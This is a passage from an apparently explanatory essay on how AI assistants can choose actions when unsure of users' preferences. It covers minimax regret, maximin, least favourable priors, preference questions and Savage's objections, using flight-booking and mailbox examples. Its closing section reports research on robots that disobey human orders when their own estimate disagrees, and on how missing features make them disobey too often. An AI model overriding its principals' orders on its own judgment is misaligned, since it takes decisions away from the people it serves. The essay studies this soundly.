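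An analyst who stops early still has a range for the minimax regret. Step 1 gives a lower bound, because the adversary can use only the pairs on the list. Step 2 gives an upper bound, because it calculates the true largest regret of an actual policy. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the bounds narrowed quickly in the early rounds.

If the final policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward function in the set. This limit covers every user whose utility function is in the set, but not users whose utility functions are outside it. The stopping rule that Chajewska and colleagues used for prenatal testing limited only the average loss, so an individual woman could lose much more.

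### Asking questions without a prior

If δ is too large to accept, the system can ask the user about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's current interval, so either answer halves the interval. They compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the widest interval. The other first multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state, because a reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the current regret.

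On 20 random problems, the weighted method reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. It found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove it. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. The method that picked the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly, because most of the information it gathered did not affect the decision.

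Regan and Boutilier also tried a problem in which two computer servers shared three units of capacity. It had 900 rewards, each of which could require a demanding simulation to work out. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the rewards. Questions chosen using maximin policies covered 68 per cent of the rewards and led to worse policies. In the random problems, the regret-based method produced better worst-case scores than the methods designed to maximise them, except at the very beginning, because its questions were more useful.

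The experiments favoured the method because the simulated user answered every question correctly and the true reward function always lay within the initial limits. One wrong answer would permanently remove the true function from the set, and the algorithm would then report a low regret that did not apply to this user. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### How hard is the search?

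The minimax regret policy is easy to find for a short list of reward functions if the system may randomise its actions and the designer knows how the world responds to them. The designer works out the best possible score for each function, then solves a single linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. The problem is harder when the set of reward functions has too many corners to list. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax regret policy for such sets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every problem of this kind.

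The adversary's search in step 2 takes the most computation. Regan and Boutilier's exact version has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, which made it practical only for small problems. When they let these variables take fractional values, the search was much faster and its average error was well under 10 per cent. But the approximate search can miss the worst reward function, so any error it makes is an underestimate of the largest regret. This hardly matters for choosing the next question, but it matters a lot to an analyst who wants to promise that no user loses more than δ.

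Later algorithms reduce the work by considering only *nondominated* policies, those that are best for at least one reward function in the set, because the adversary never needs any other rival. Oh and Kim divide the feasible set into regions, with a different policy optimal in each. Their algorithm starts in one region, finds its borders, crosses each one into the neighbouring region, and continues until it has visited every region. It was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier, which had to compare each new candidate with all the policies found so far.

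The number of regions can still be enormous. A problem with 64 states and five actions has 5⁶⁴ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10⁴⁴, and in principle each could be best for some reward function. Oh and Kim's largest test problem had this many states and actions but only about 10,700 nondominated policies, because its reward functions varied in just four dimensions. An approximate version of their algorithm came within 1 per cent of the minimax regret in about half a minute. Four dimensions might be enough for the flight example, which has four features, but they are far too few to cover the broadest set of utilities an analyst could write down.

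Another way to save time is to solve the problem one step at a time. This works well for many worst-case problems, but for regret it can make the adversary too strong. Suppose an assistant books an outward and a return flight, and the slate has one traveller who loses five points on each evening flight and another who loses five on each morning flight. If the assistant books one of each, either traveller loses five points. With flexible tickets, either traveller loses three points per flight, or six in total, so the mixed booking is better. But an adversary who can pick a new traveller after each booking will pick the one who dislikes evening flights for the evening flight and the one who dislikes morning flights for the morning flight, for a regret of ten. The flexible tickets then look better, even though no traveller on the slate would lose ten points on the mixed booking.

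*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) presents a method for calculating regret step by step. It gives the exact minimax regret when the uncertainties about different actions are independent, as when each reward has its own limits. When the uncertainties are linked, as with the two travellers, the method lets the adversary change its choice only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute.

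The search is also hard when the system may neither toss coins nor remember what has happened. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove this for finite lists of decision problems by a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Imagine an assistant that has to fix a long series of yes-or-no settings for many users. Each user has three wishes about the settings and is content if at least one comes true. Anyone can please a single user, but deciding whether some series of settings pleases everybody is 3-SAT, and a policy with zero regret exists exactly when such a series does. (In the actual proof, each user is a separate possible world in which the same actions lead to different states.)

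Lutz and colleagues' algorithm fixes the policy's actions a few at a time. It abandons a partial policy if even the best way of filling in the remaining actions would be worse than a policy it has already found. Given five minutes per problem, it found a policy and proved it optimal on nine of 13 test problems, while the best earlier exact method did so on three. Larger problems were not always harder. The algorithm solved a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 candidate models in nine seconds, but it did not finish a 64-state grid with five candidates.

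They also prepared several policies, assuming that someone would identify the correct candidate just before the system started. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on every benchmark, and on two of them it eliminated regret entirely. If slates of users behave the same way, sorting people into two groups before deployment could prevent much of the worst-case loss.

None of these exact methods would work for a large neural network, but a designer can train an approximate adversary alongside it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, did this with a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In ordinary training the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner scores nearly as well as one that looks for cheese. An adversary that maximises regret will move the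 cheese until running to the corner no longer scores well. They prove that a policy close enough to the minimax regret can lose only a small amount of reward through this mistake. Existing training methods do not always get that close, and some of the trained mice still went to the corner, though fewer than with ordinary training. The adversary varied only the maze, whereas an analyst testing a slate of utilities would have to vary the goal.

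### A slate can be too broad

Hadfield-Menell advised making the set of utilities as broad as possible. If an analyst took this literally, the set would include the negative of every utility function, and doing nothing would then be the best option under the worst-case test.

Suppose that whenever the set of utilities U contains u it also contains −u, that doing nothing scores zero under every function in U, and that a policy's effects do not depend on which function is the true one. If u gives a policy π a score of c, then −u gives it −c. One of these scores is at most zero, so no policy has a better worst case than doing nothing. Another policy ties with it only if every function in U gives that policy exactly zero.

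The proof doesn't depend on how capable the system is, so a better planner would not help. Communication can help because it breaks the third condition. Suppose one traveller values an aisle seat at +5 and a window seat at −5, another has the opposite preferences, and leaving the choice to the airline is worth zero to both. An assistant that has to guess cannot guarantee more than zero. If it can ask, which lowers the value by one point, the same policy gives each traveller the seat they prefer, and the worst case rises to 4.

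Maximin can favour doing nothing even when the assistant can ask the user what they want. Suppose the dawn flight could be worth 10, −10, 30 or −30 to the user. A user who doesn't want the flight loses a point by being asked, so maximin favours letting the fare go without asking. Minimax regret favours asking, which has a largest regret of 1, compared with 30 for either booking or letting the fare go. If the assistant cannot ask, the minimax regret policy is to toss a fair coin, which has a largest expected regret of 15 and is mathematically correct, but is a poor way to decide whether to buy a ticket.

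A single extreme member can also make a maximin test useless. If the original slate included another user who scored every policy at −50, every policy would have a lowest score of −50, and all would tie under maximin. This user would not affect minimax regret, because no policy would do better for them than any other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a similar weakness in training, in which a system trained to raise its lowest score can still learn the wrong goal if some situations allow only low scores.

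The analyst therefore has to decide which utility functions to leave out, perhaps using data on what people have wanted. A range of feature weights that is symmetric around zero, such as the range from −1 to 1 common in this field, automatically includes the negative of every utility function it covers, even though few people want their assistant to make their lives worse.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

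Even with a sensible slate, the analyst has to put its members on comparable scales. A planner that considered only the worst score booked the flight because 40 points were added to all the late riser's scores. Adding a constant doesn't change regret, because it raises the best possible score and the actual score by the same amount.

Changing the unit does affect regret. If the thrifty user's scores are five times as large, letting the fare go has a regret of 50 instead of 10. Booking still has a largest regret of 30, so an assistant that must do one or the other now books. A common remedy is to score each user's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Each user then has a regret of 1 when the assistant makes the wrong choice, so the late riser's loss, originally three times the thrifty user's, no longer counts for more. The analyst can't tell from the users' choices how their units compare,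 and so needs another basis for comparing them.

| Decision rule | Adding a constant to one utility function | Multiplying one utility function by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Average under a prior | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the choice |

Regret also depends on which policies the system could have followed, so adding an option it would never choose can change its choice. Suppose the airline adds a prepaid package worth 35 to the thrifty user and −100 to the late riser. The assistant would never buy the package, because the package's largest regret is 100. But letting the fare go now has a regret of 35, since the thrifty user could have had the package, while the largest regret of booking is still 30. An assistant that must pick one option outright therefore switches from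 letting the fare go to booking it.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell recalled that his first attempt at risk-averse planning with inferred utility functions "totally failed", and that he took a long time to trace the failure to the problem of constants. Adding a constant to people's reward functions doesn't change how they behave, so behaviour cannot reveal the constant. *Inverse Reward Design* contains a formal version of this point: shifting all the features in the training environment leaves the inferred distribution over reward functions unchanged. The constants drifted at random as the algorithm drew samples from this distribution, so when the planner looked for the lowest score, it mostly found the sample with the lowest constant.

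Suppose the algorithm draws three reward functions for the flight. Compared with letting the fare go, booking scores 10 points higher in the first, 8 points higher in the second and 30 points lower in the third. The random constants are 0, −60 and 50.

| Sampled function | Book | Let the fare go |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | −52 | −60 |
| Third | 20 | 50 |
| Lowest score | −52 | −60 |

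The planner books, even though one sample is a clear warning against booking. The second function has the lowest constant, so it alone determines the choice.

Hadfield-Menell's solution was to choose a reference point to which every reward function must assign the same value. If letting the fare go is set to zero, booking scores 10, 8 and −30, and the planner lets the fare go. If booking is set to zero instead, letting the fare go scores −10, −8 and 30, and the planner books. The planner departs from the reference point only if every function on the slate gives another policy more than zero. The reference point is therefore the system's fallback when it is very uncertain. As Hadfield-Menell put it, "you have to say what to do in that case", because the system cannot work this out from its own uncertainty.

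A fallback that is harmless for flights may not be harmless elsewhere. For example, an assistant that orders a patient's medicine should not treat doing nothing as the safe option. Minimax regret avoids choosing one fallback for everybody by setting the zero for each reward function at the best score any policy could achieve under it. A policy's score under each function is then the negative of its regret, so a maximin planner using these scores would choose the minimax regret policy.

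### When preferences change between rounds

So far, the adversary has picked one utility function and kept it. In the July 2026 work on learning algorithms for assistance games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preference change in every round. They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned).

Someone who knew the whole sequence of preferences would choose the best pair of rules, one for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each human action. The min-max guarantee limits regret relative to this pair for every sequence fixed in advance, with α equal to 1 − 1/e (about 0.63).

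With general-purpose learning algorithms, the regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. It grows only as the square root of T if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that the human can use to send the assistant a new policy. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds with the general-purpose algorithms, but only 100 times as many with the code.

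The guarantee requires both players to follow the algorithms. The human's algorithm repeatedly works out what a planner controlling both players would do, then plays the human's part, which is a lot to expect of a customer. The guarantee also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put rewards between 0 and 1. If every reward in a game is between 0.9 and 1, any policy would exceed the guarantee, because 63 per cent of the best possible total is at most 0.63 per round.

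No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the optimum unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in the class NP (RP = NP), which is widely believed to be false. To see why, suppose that the human can send k different signals, and that each of the assistant's responses satisfies some of the possible preferences. The human and assistant have to choose k responses that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of its optimum was already known to be NP-hard. Better data about the human would not remove this limit, which holds even when the pair knows exactly how common each preference is.

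The other impossibility result concerns an adversary who watches the game and picks each preference in response. Suppose there are ten preferences and nine signals, and the human and the assistant earn a point whenever the assistant identifies the current preference. With hindsight, a fixed pair of policies could give each of the nine most common preferences its own signal and be right at least 90 per cent of the time. During play, the human and the assistant make any random choices independently, so the assistant can identify a preference more than half the time only if some signal leads it to guess that preference more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one preference, so at least one of the ten is identified at most half the time, and the adversary can pick it.

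The pair therefore scores at least 0.4 points per round less than the best fixed policies, however long they play. They cannot reach even 63 per cent of the hindsight score, about 0.57 per round. The guarantee from the July work does not cover a user whose preferences react to what the assistant does, as they might when a system recommends news or videos.

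## When do the two methods recommend different actions?

Suppose an email assistant can tidy a new user's mailbox before it knows anything about that user. It can permanently delete old messages (the bold policy), move them to an archive (the cautious policy) or do nothing. According to the company's records, 90 per cent of users just want a clean mailbox, 9 per cent sometimes search for old messages, and 1 per cent are record-keepers, who need every message for a lawsuit or a tax audit. The table assumes that the designer has put the users' utilities on a common scale.

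| Policy | Tidy users (90%) | Searchers (9%) | Record-keepers (1%) | Average under fitted prior | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 4 | −100 | 8.36 | −100 | 100 |
| Cautious | 6 | 5 | −5 | 5.80 | −5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A designer who trusts the fitted prior chooses the bold policy because it has the highest average reward. The assistant does nothing under maximin and archives under minimax regret.

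The distinction between utility and regret matters only to a designer without a prior. If the assistant knew every user's type, it would earn an average utility of 9.45. A policy's average regret is 9.45 minus its average utility, so the policy with the highest average utility also has the lowest average regret. The bold policy's average regret is only 1.09, even though its regret is 100 for every record-keeper.

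The same caution applies to theorems about average regret. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) study a learner that repeatedly draws one model of the world at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. They prove that its regret grows at the best possible rate for any prior. But this regret is an average over the prior, so the theorem does not limit how much any one record-keeper could lose.

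Whether the rules lead to different choices depends on how common record-keepers are. Suppose there are always ten tidy users for each searcher. The bold policy beats the cautious one by an average of 3.55 points across these two groups, but is 95 points worse for record-keepers. If record-keepers make up a share p of all users, the bold policy is better on average when 3.55(1 − p) > 95p, or when p is below about 3.6 per cent. Between 3.6 and about 54 per cent, the cautious policy has the highest average, so the prior and minimax regret lead to the same choice. The prior and maximin lead to the same choice only when record-keepers make up more than 54 per cent of users.

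Whether the methods disagree also depends on how many points a record-keeper loses when their messages are deleted. If 1 per cent of people are record-keepers, the bold policy has the highest average until that loss exceeds 356 points. Minimax regret rules the policy out once the loss exceeds 5 points.

### How wrong can the fitted prior be?

The true share of record-keepers could be more than three times the fitted 1 per cent without changing the best policy. A designer can check this margin by surveying 82 randomly chosen users. If record-keepers made up 3.6 per cent of users, a sample of that size would contain none of them only about one time in twenty, so finding none rules out a share that high at 95 per cent confidence.

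Even if the fitted 1 per cent is exactly right, 56 per cent of surveys of this size will include at least one record-keeper. A designer who finds exactly one needs a sample of about 130 to reach the same confidence.

Now suppose that deleting a record-keeper's messages loses a court case, and the penalty is 10,000 points instead of 100. The bold policy is then best only if fewer than about one user in 2,800 is a record-keeper. To rule out a higher share, a designer would need to observe about 8,400 users and find no record-keepers. Even the fitted prior would now favour archiving, because the bold policy averages about −91 points if 1 per cent of users are record-keepers. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the loss, so a designer is least likely to have enough data about the rare disasters that matter most.

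These figures apply when the designer draws users independently and at random from the people who will use the assistant, and can tell which of them are record-keepers. If record-keepers are half as likely as others to answer the survey, the designer needs about 160 users instead of 82, and if they never answer, no sample is large enough.

The worst-case choices don't need a survey, but they can score much lower. If the fitted prior is right, archiving instead of deleting for a million users gains 10,000 record-keepers 95 points each (950,000 in total) and the searchers 90,000, but loses the tidy users 3.6 million. Doing nothing would score 8.36 million points lower than the bold policy across the whole population.

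### The least favourable prior

So far the assistant has had to pick a single policy. Suppose it can instead choose at random, archiving with probability 10/11 and doing nothing otherwise. A tidy user's expected regret is then 10/11 × 4 + 1/11 × 10, or about 4.55. A record-keeper's is 10/11 × 5, also about 4.55, and a searcher's is about 0.45. The largest expected regret has fallen from 5 to about 4.55.

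No policy has a smaller largest regret than the random policy. An imaginary population of 5/11 tidy users and 6/11 record-keepers, with no searchers, shows why. The bold policy averages −50 in this population, while archiving and doing nothing both average 0, so no policy can average more than 0. An assistant that knew each user's type would average 4.55, by deleting for the tidy users and doing nothing for the record-keepers. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 4.55 here, and a regret at least that large for at least one type of user. The random policy's largest regret is exactly 4.55, so it is the minimax regret policy.

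This imaginary population is the least favourable prior, the one under which even the best policy has the highest average regret. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, defined such priors for statistical decisions and proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax policy is also the best response to one. The link comes from the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games. Write L(π, p) for the average regret of policy π under prior p. The theorem then states that

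min over π of [ max over p of L(π, p) ] = max over p of [ min over π of L(π, p) ].

On the left side, the designer commits to a policy and the adversary responds with the worst prior. On the right side, the adversary commits to a prior and the designer responds with the best policy. Whoever moves second has more information, so the left side can never be smaller than the right. The two sides are equal if there are finitely many types and basic policies and the designer can randomise. The order of play matters if the assistant has to pick a single policy without randomising, because the left side is then 5 while the right side is still 4.55.

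An assistant that follows the minimax regret policy thus acts as though record-keepers made up 55 per cent of users, although they make up 1 per cent in the company's records. At a 55 per cent share, the loss from archiving for record-keepers cancels the gain from archiving for tidy users. This share depends only on the utilities in the table, so new data about how common each type is would not change it. Increasing the bold policy's loss from 100 to 10,000 would not change it either, because that policy is already far from the best response.

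Maximin has least favourable priors of its own. One of them makes every user a record-keeper, and the best response is to do nothing.

Finding the least favourable prior does not always settle what to do. In the imaginary population, archiving, doing nothing and every mixture of the two have the same average. But doing nothing has a largest regret of 10, and only the 10/11 mixture lowers it to 4.55. A designer who trained any policy that was best for that prior could easily get one without the guarantee.

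### Worst-case priors for systems that learn

The calculation is much harder for a system that takes many steps and learns along the way. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies this case in reinforcement learning, where systems learn to act from the rewards they receive. The system is uncertain about its whole environment, including what happens after each action, whereas a prior over human utilities covers only the rewards. But most of the paper's theory assumes that the system knows the reward function and has to learn how the world responds to its actions.

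Buening and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which nature picks a prior over environments and the system picks a policy, and neither sees the other's choice. They score policies by regret so that nature cannot make every policy tie by picking environments without rewards. They prove that the minimax theorem holds when there are finitely many environments, states and actions and the task has a fixed length. The proof needs only that average regret is a weighted sum over both policies and environments. That is also true when the environments differ only in their rewards, so the result carries over to a finite set of utility functions. They left open whether the theorem holds for infinite families of environments.

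The first experiment used slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The system's average regret was highest when the prior gave it no reason to favour one machine over another. With two machines, and with each later reward counting for 10 per cent less than the one before, the worst prior gave somewhat more weight to chances near 0 or 1 than a uniform prior does. The worst prior changed with the number of machines and the discount on later rewards. A designer who assumes a uniform prior to be careful is therefore not preparing for the worst case, even in a problem this simple.

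The second experiment compared the minimax policy with the policy that is best under a uniform prior. On five sets of 16 randomly generated environments, the minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret. This had to happen, because the minimax policy minimises worst-case regret and the researchers could calculate it almost exactly.

The third experiment is more informative. It allowed infinitely many environments, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, so the researchers could only approximate the minimax policy, which they did by adjusting the policy and the prior in turn. They tested the result under six priors, including the uniform prior, the worst prior they had found, two blends of those, and a single standard test environment. Taking all six together, the minimax policy was more robust than the best response to either the uniform prior or the worst prior. Its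 advantage over the best response to the worst prior fits the problem of ties in the mailbox example. However, the environments were tiny, and an approximate solution is not guaranteed to be robust to untested priors.

*Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the question of what people want, because its environments differ only in the reward function. In its simplest example, a system picks a position from 0 to 20. The goal is equally likely to be position 0 or any position from 11 to 20, and the score is minus the squared distance from the goal. Position 14, near the mean of the possible goals, gives the best average score, while position 10, halfway between the extremes, gives the best worst-case score. (The paper gives 16 and 11, which do not match its formula.) The least favourable prior assigns a probability of 50 per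 cent to each of the goals 0 and 20, up from 9 per cent each.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that training for the worst case can cycle if an adversary keeps switching to whichever reward function is currently worst for the system. When the system picks 0, the adversary sets the goal at 20. When the system moves to 20, the adversary switches to 0, and neither settles in the middle. The researchers propose *fictitious play*, in which each side responds to the average of everything the other has done so far. On a task where a simulated point had to cross a field of zones that might carry bonuses or penalties, fictitious play found a policy with the best worst case, while the simple adversary kept cycling. Neither method succeeded when a simulated car replaced the point.

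The unknown preferences may also belong to someone working with the system. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained a system to cooperate with partners it had never met. The training partners differed in how much they cared about others' rewards and how strongly they disliked losses. The system trained against the worst mixture of these partners instead of a uniform one. For a finite set of partners, an exact solution's score on the worst mixture is a lower bound on its average score for any mixture of them. In coordination tasks that included cooking, this approach was more robust than training the system with copies of itself or on a uniform mixture of partners.

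### The case against ignoring frequency

Suppose the company discovers that record-keepers are one in a million users instead of one in a hundred. The fitted prior changes, but maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choices as before, because the slate still has the same three types. Many Bayesians think this discredits the worst-case rules. The statistician Leonard Savage made a version of this objection in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He considered groups that must act together, and called the minimax rule for such groups "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it. His groups agreed on utilities and disagreed about the facts, but the objection applies equally well to users with different preferences about their mailboxes.

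Someone who uses maximin may also ignore evidence about the case at hand. In an example of Savage's, a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it scores −1. Using it scores 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 99 times in 100. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test will still use it one time in 100, so their expected score is −1.09. Always replacing the ladder guarantees −1, so a maximin chooser replaces it whatever the test shows.

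In the ladder example, minimax regret favors following the test. Without the test, the best random policy has a largest regret of about 1.64, and following the test reduces this to 0.09. The objection about individual evidence is therefore a good reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin, as Savage thought. The objection about frequency applies to both rules.

Minimax regret can also accept a large loss in some cases for a very small gain in others. In an example that Savage credits to Herman Rubin, someone tosses a coin 100,000 times and has to estimate its chance of landing heads, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The usual estimate is the share of heads in the sample. The minimax estimate shifts this share slightly towards one half. If the coin is exactly fair, the shift reduces the expected penalty by about 0.6 per cent. If the true chance is 0.8, it increases the expected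 penalty by about 55 per cent. The minimax estimate is better only when the true chance lies between about 0.46 and 0.54, and few people are sure enough of that in advance to choose it.

More generally, Wald proved that, under certain conditions, any policy that is not the best response to some prior can be replaced by one that is never worse and is sometimes better. A designer who rejects priors but avoids policies that can be improved in this way will therefore still choose a policy that some prior would justify. In the mailbox example, that prior makes 55 per cent of users record-keepers. Savage came to think that such results lead almost inevitably to personal probabilities, which express someone's own judgment. In his 1971 preface to the revised edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

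The argument is weaker than it seems, because a designer who archives for most users need not believe the 55 per cent. The designer can choose the policy for its guarantee that regret will be no larger than 4.55, but does have to justify the lower average that comes with this guarantee. If the fitted prior is right, the random policy averages 5.27 points per user, about 3.1 less than the bold policy. Anyone who is confident in the 1 per cent has good reason to think that too large a loss.

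### When there are no frequencies to trust

Wald defended minimax on the grounds that in many problems nobody can assume a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the person deciding usually doesn't know it. For example, a company opening in a new country may have no records of its future users there. It can't use the true frequencies of their reward functions because it doesn't know them, and if it made some up, it would get a precise average that no evidence supports.

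Savage accepted part of this. In 1954 he described a minimax user arguing with someone who recommends a different act because of long experience or a tip. The minimax user can answer that their own loss has a known and tolerable limit, while the other act has no such limit. Savage thought that even a believer in personal probability might reason this way, because people's probabilities are often too vague to act on. But he found the answer convincing only when the minimax loss is small compared with what other serious options could lose, leaving aside nearly incredible circumstances. The mailbox example meets this condition when record-keepers are 1 per cent of users, since the choice is between regrets of 4.55 and 100. It is much harder to argue that it does when they are one in a million.

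Savage was less willing to use minimax for uncertainty about what the public wants. In one of his examples, a paper napkin manufacturer has to decide how much to spend on checking quality without knowing how customers will react to bad napkins. He observed that if the manufacturer cannot study its customers and assumes the worst about them, the minimax rule leads it to stop making napkins altogether. He believed that manufacturers in practice do, and must, rely on their own judgment about the public, even when they use minimax for the quality of the product. A prior over human utilities describes the same kind of uncertainty as the manufacturer's uncertainty about its customers.

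The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler later gave the worst-case method a more systematic foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), which begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. A second also holds 100 black and red balls, but nobody knows how many of each. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn. No single prior can explain this, because it would have to make both black and red less than 50 per cent likely in the second urn.

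Gilboa and Schmeidler attribute this to people having too little information about the second urn to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. Suppose a winning bet pays $100, and someone thinks the share of black balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. If their utility is proportional to money, they value a bet on either colour at $40 for the second urn and $50 for the first.

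They prove that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of these are standard, such as consistency in ranking the options. Two do the real work:

- If someone is indifferent between two bets, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. For the second urn, a coin toss between black and red gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.
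- Mixing two bets with the same sure prize, in the same proportions, does not change which one the person prefers.

The usual Bayesian theory has a stronger version of the second condition, which allows mixing with any bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because mixing with an uncertain bet can offset a risk, which people may reasonably care about. Bayesians who think rationality requires the stronger condition will not accept this, and the Ellsberg choices alone cannot refute them, because evidence of how people choose does not settle how they should choose.

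The theorem shows that the two methods are extremes of a single rule. The designer maximises the ordinary average when the set contains only one prior, and follows maximin when it contains every possible prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler present their result as support for Wald's criterion, which they distinguish from Savage's version based on regret.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper that builds on this work, distinguishes two senses in which one option can be better than another. In the first, its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. In the second, its minimum expected utility across the set is at least as high. Suppose the mailbox designer knows only that record-keepers make up at most 5 per cent of users and that tidy users outnumber searchers ten to one. Some priors that fit these facts favour deleting and others favour archiving, so neither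 policy is better in the first sense. Archiving is better in the second, with a minimum of 5.36 compared with 3.98 for deleting. If a survey then lowers the limit on record-keepers to 3 per cent, deleting is better under every remaining prior, so the designer no longer has to decide which prior to believe.

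## Can later observations correct a bad prior?

A survey can improve a prior before anyone uses the assistant. Once in use, the assistant can also learn from the person it works for, which is often enough to correct a prior that gave the right utility function too little weight.

Suppose a new user of the email assistant is a record-keeper, a type the fitted prior gives a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. The assistant sees the user do five things, such as opening a three-year-old invoice, that are each three times as likely from a record-keeper as from anyone else. Each observation triples the odds, so after five they are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent. The assistant should switch from deleting to archiving after only two observations, because they raise the probability to 8.3 per cent, and archiving has the higher average reward once it passes about 3.6 per cent.

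Correcting a far worse prior takes only a few more observations, because each one multiplies the odds. If the prior probability that the user is a record-keeper is one in a million, 13 observations of this kind would make it more likely than not, compared with five if the prior is 1 per cent.

Real evidence is usually more mixed. Suppose record-keepers search their old mail on 60 per cent of days and everyone else on 20 per cent. Each day with a search triples the odds that the user is a record-keeper, and each day without one halves them. If the user is a record-keeper, the odds take about 12 days on average to rise from 1:99 to 1:1.

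The correction goes wrong if the assistant counts the same evidence several times. Five searches in one afternoon for one lost invoice may provide little more evidence than a single search, in which case the probability should be about 3 per cent, not 71. Later observations also can't help if the assistant deleted the old messages on its first day, and wrong prior weights do most of their harm through early, irreversible decisions like this.

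### When a feature is missing

Now suppose the assistant moves old messages to a trash folder, where the user has a month to rescue them. She is happy to lose most of her old mail but wants to keep everything from her late father. He sent 20 of the first 100 messages the assistant moves, and she rescues those 20. The assistant's candidate utility functions have no feature for the sender. It considers only tidy users, who rescue 5 per cent of messages, and record-keepers, who rescue 50 per cent.

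The evidence favours the tidy user by about 200 to 1. An assistant that started from even odds is now more than 99 per cent sure that she is tidy, and it may stop using the trash folder. Yet a tidy user would rescue 20 or more messages out of 100 only about once in ten million times, and a record-keeper would be even less likely to rescue 20 or fewer. The posterior doesn't show that both candidates fit the data poorly, because it only compares them with each other.

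*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the same point about robots that track their uncertainty: they estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. It proposes estimating how well the available hypotheses explain the person's behavior and using that estimate to decide how to learn from it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot whose estimate falls below a threshold stops adjusting the weights on its existing features and tries to learn a new one. A careless user could also produce a poor fit, so the test can detect a problem without identifying its cause.

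In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the harm from missing features in a repeated game. In each round, a simulated human orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot can obey or take a different one. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its ten features, which have random values, and only the human knows the weights. The human sometimes orders a poor action, but the probability of ordering an action rises exponentially with its reward. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate.

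Milli and colleagues measured the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying. The best robot always obeys if the human never makes mistakes, but if the human does, a robot with a correct model can earn more reward by ignoring some of the bad orders. They prove that a robot acting on its posterior mean never does worse on average than an obedient one, as long as its model is correct.

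They then gave the robot the wrong list of features. With features missing, it disobeyed too often and could earn less than a robot that simply obeyed. With irrelevant features added, it was more obedient than with the correct list, still beat the robot that simply obeyed, and eventually gained the full advantage. The results differ because of the prior's support: a robot with too many features can learn to give the extra ones zero weight, but a robot with too few cannot represent what the human wants.

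A small example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both features the robot knows about. If the two features' weights have a positive sum, the third action is best, and if the sum is negative, the first is. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. A human who orders it because of some other feature will seem to the robot to have made a mistake.

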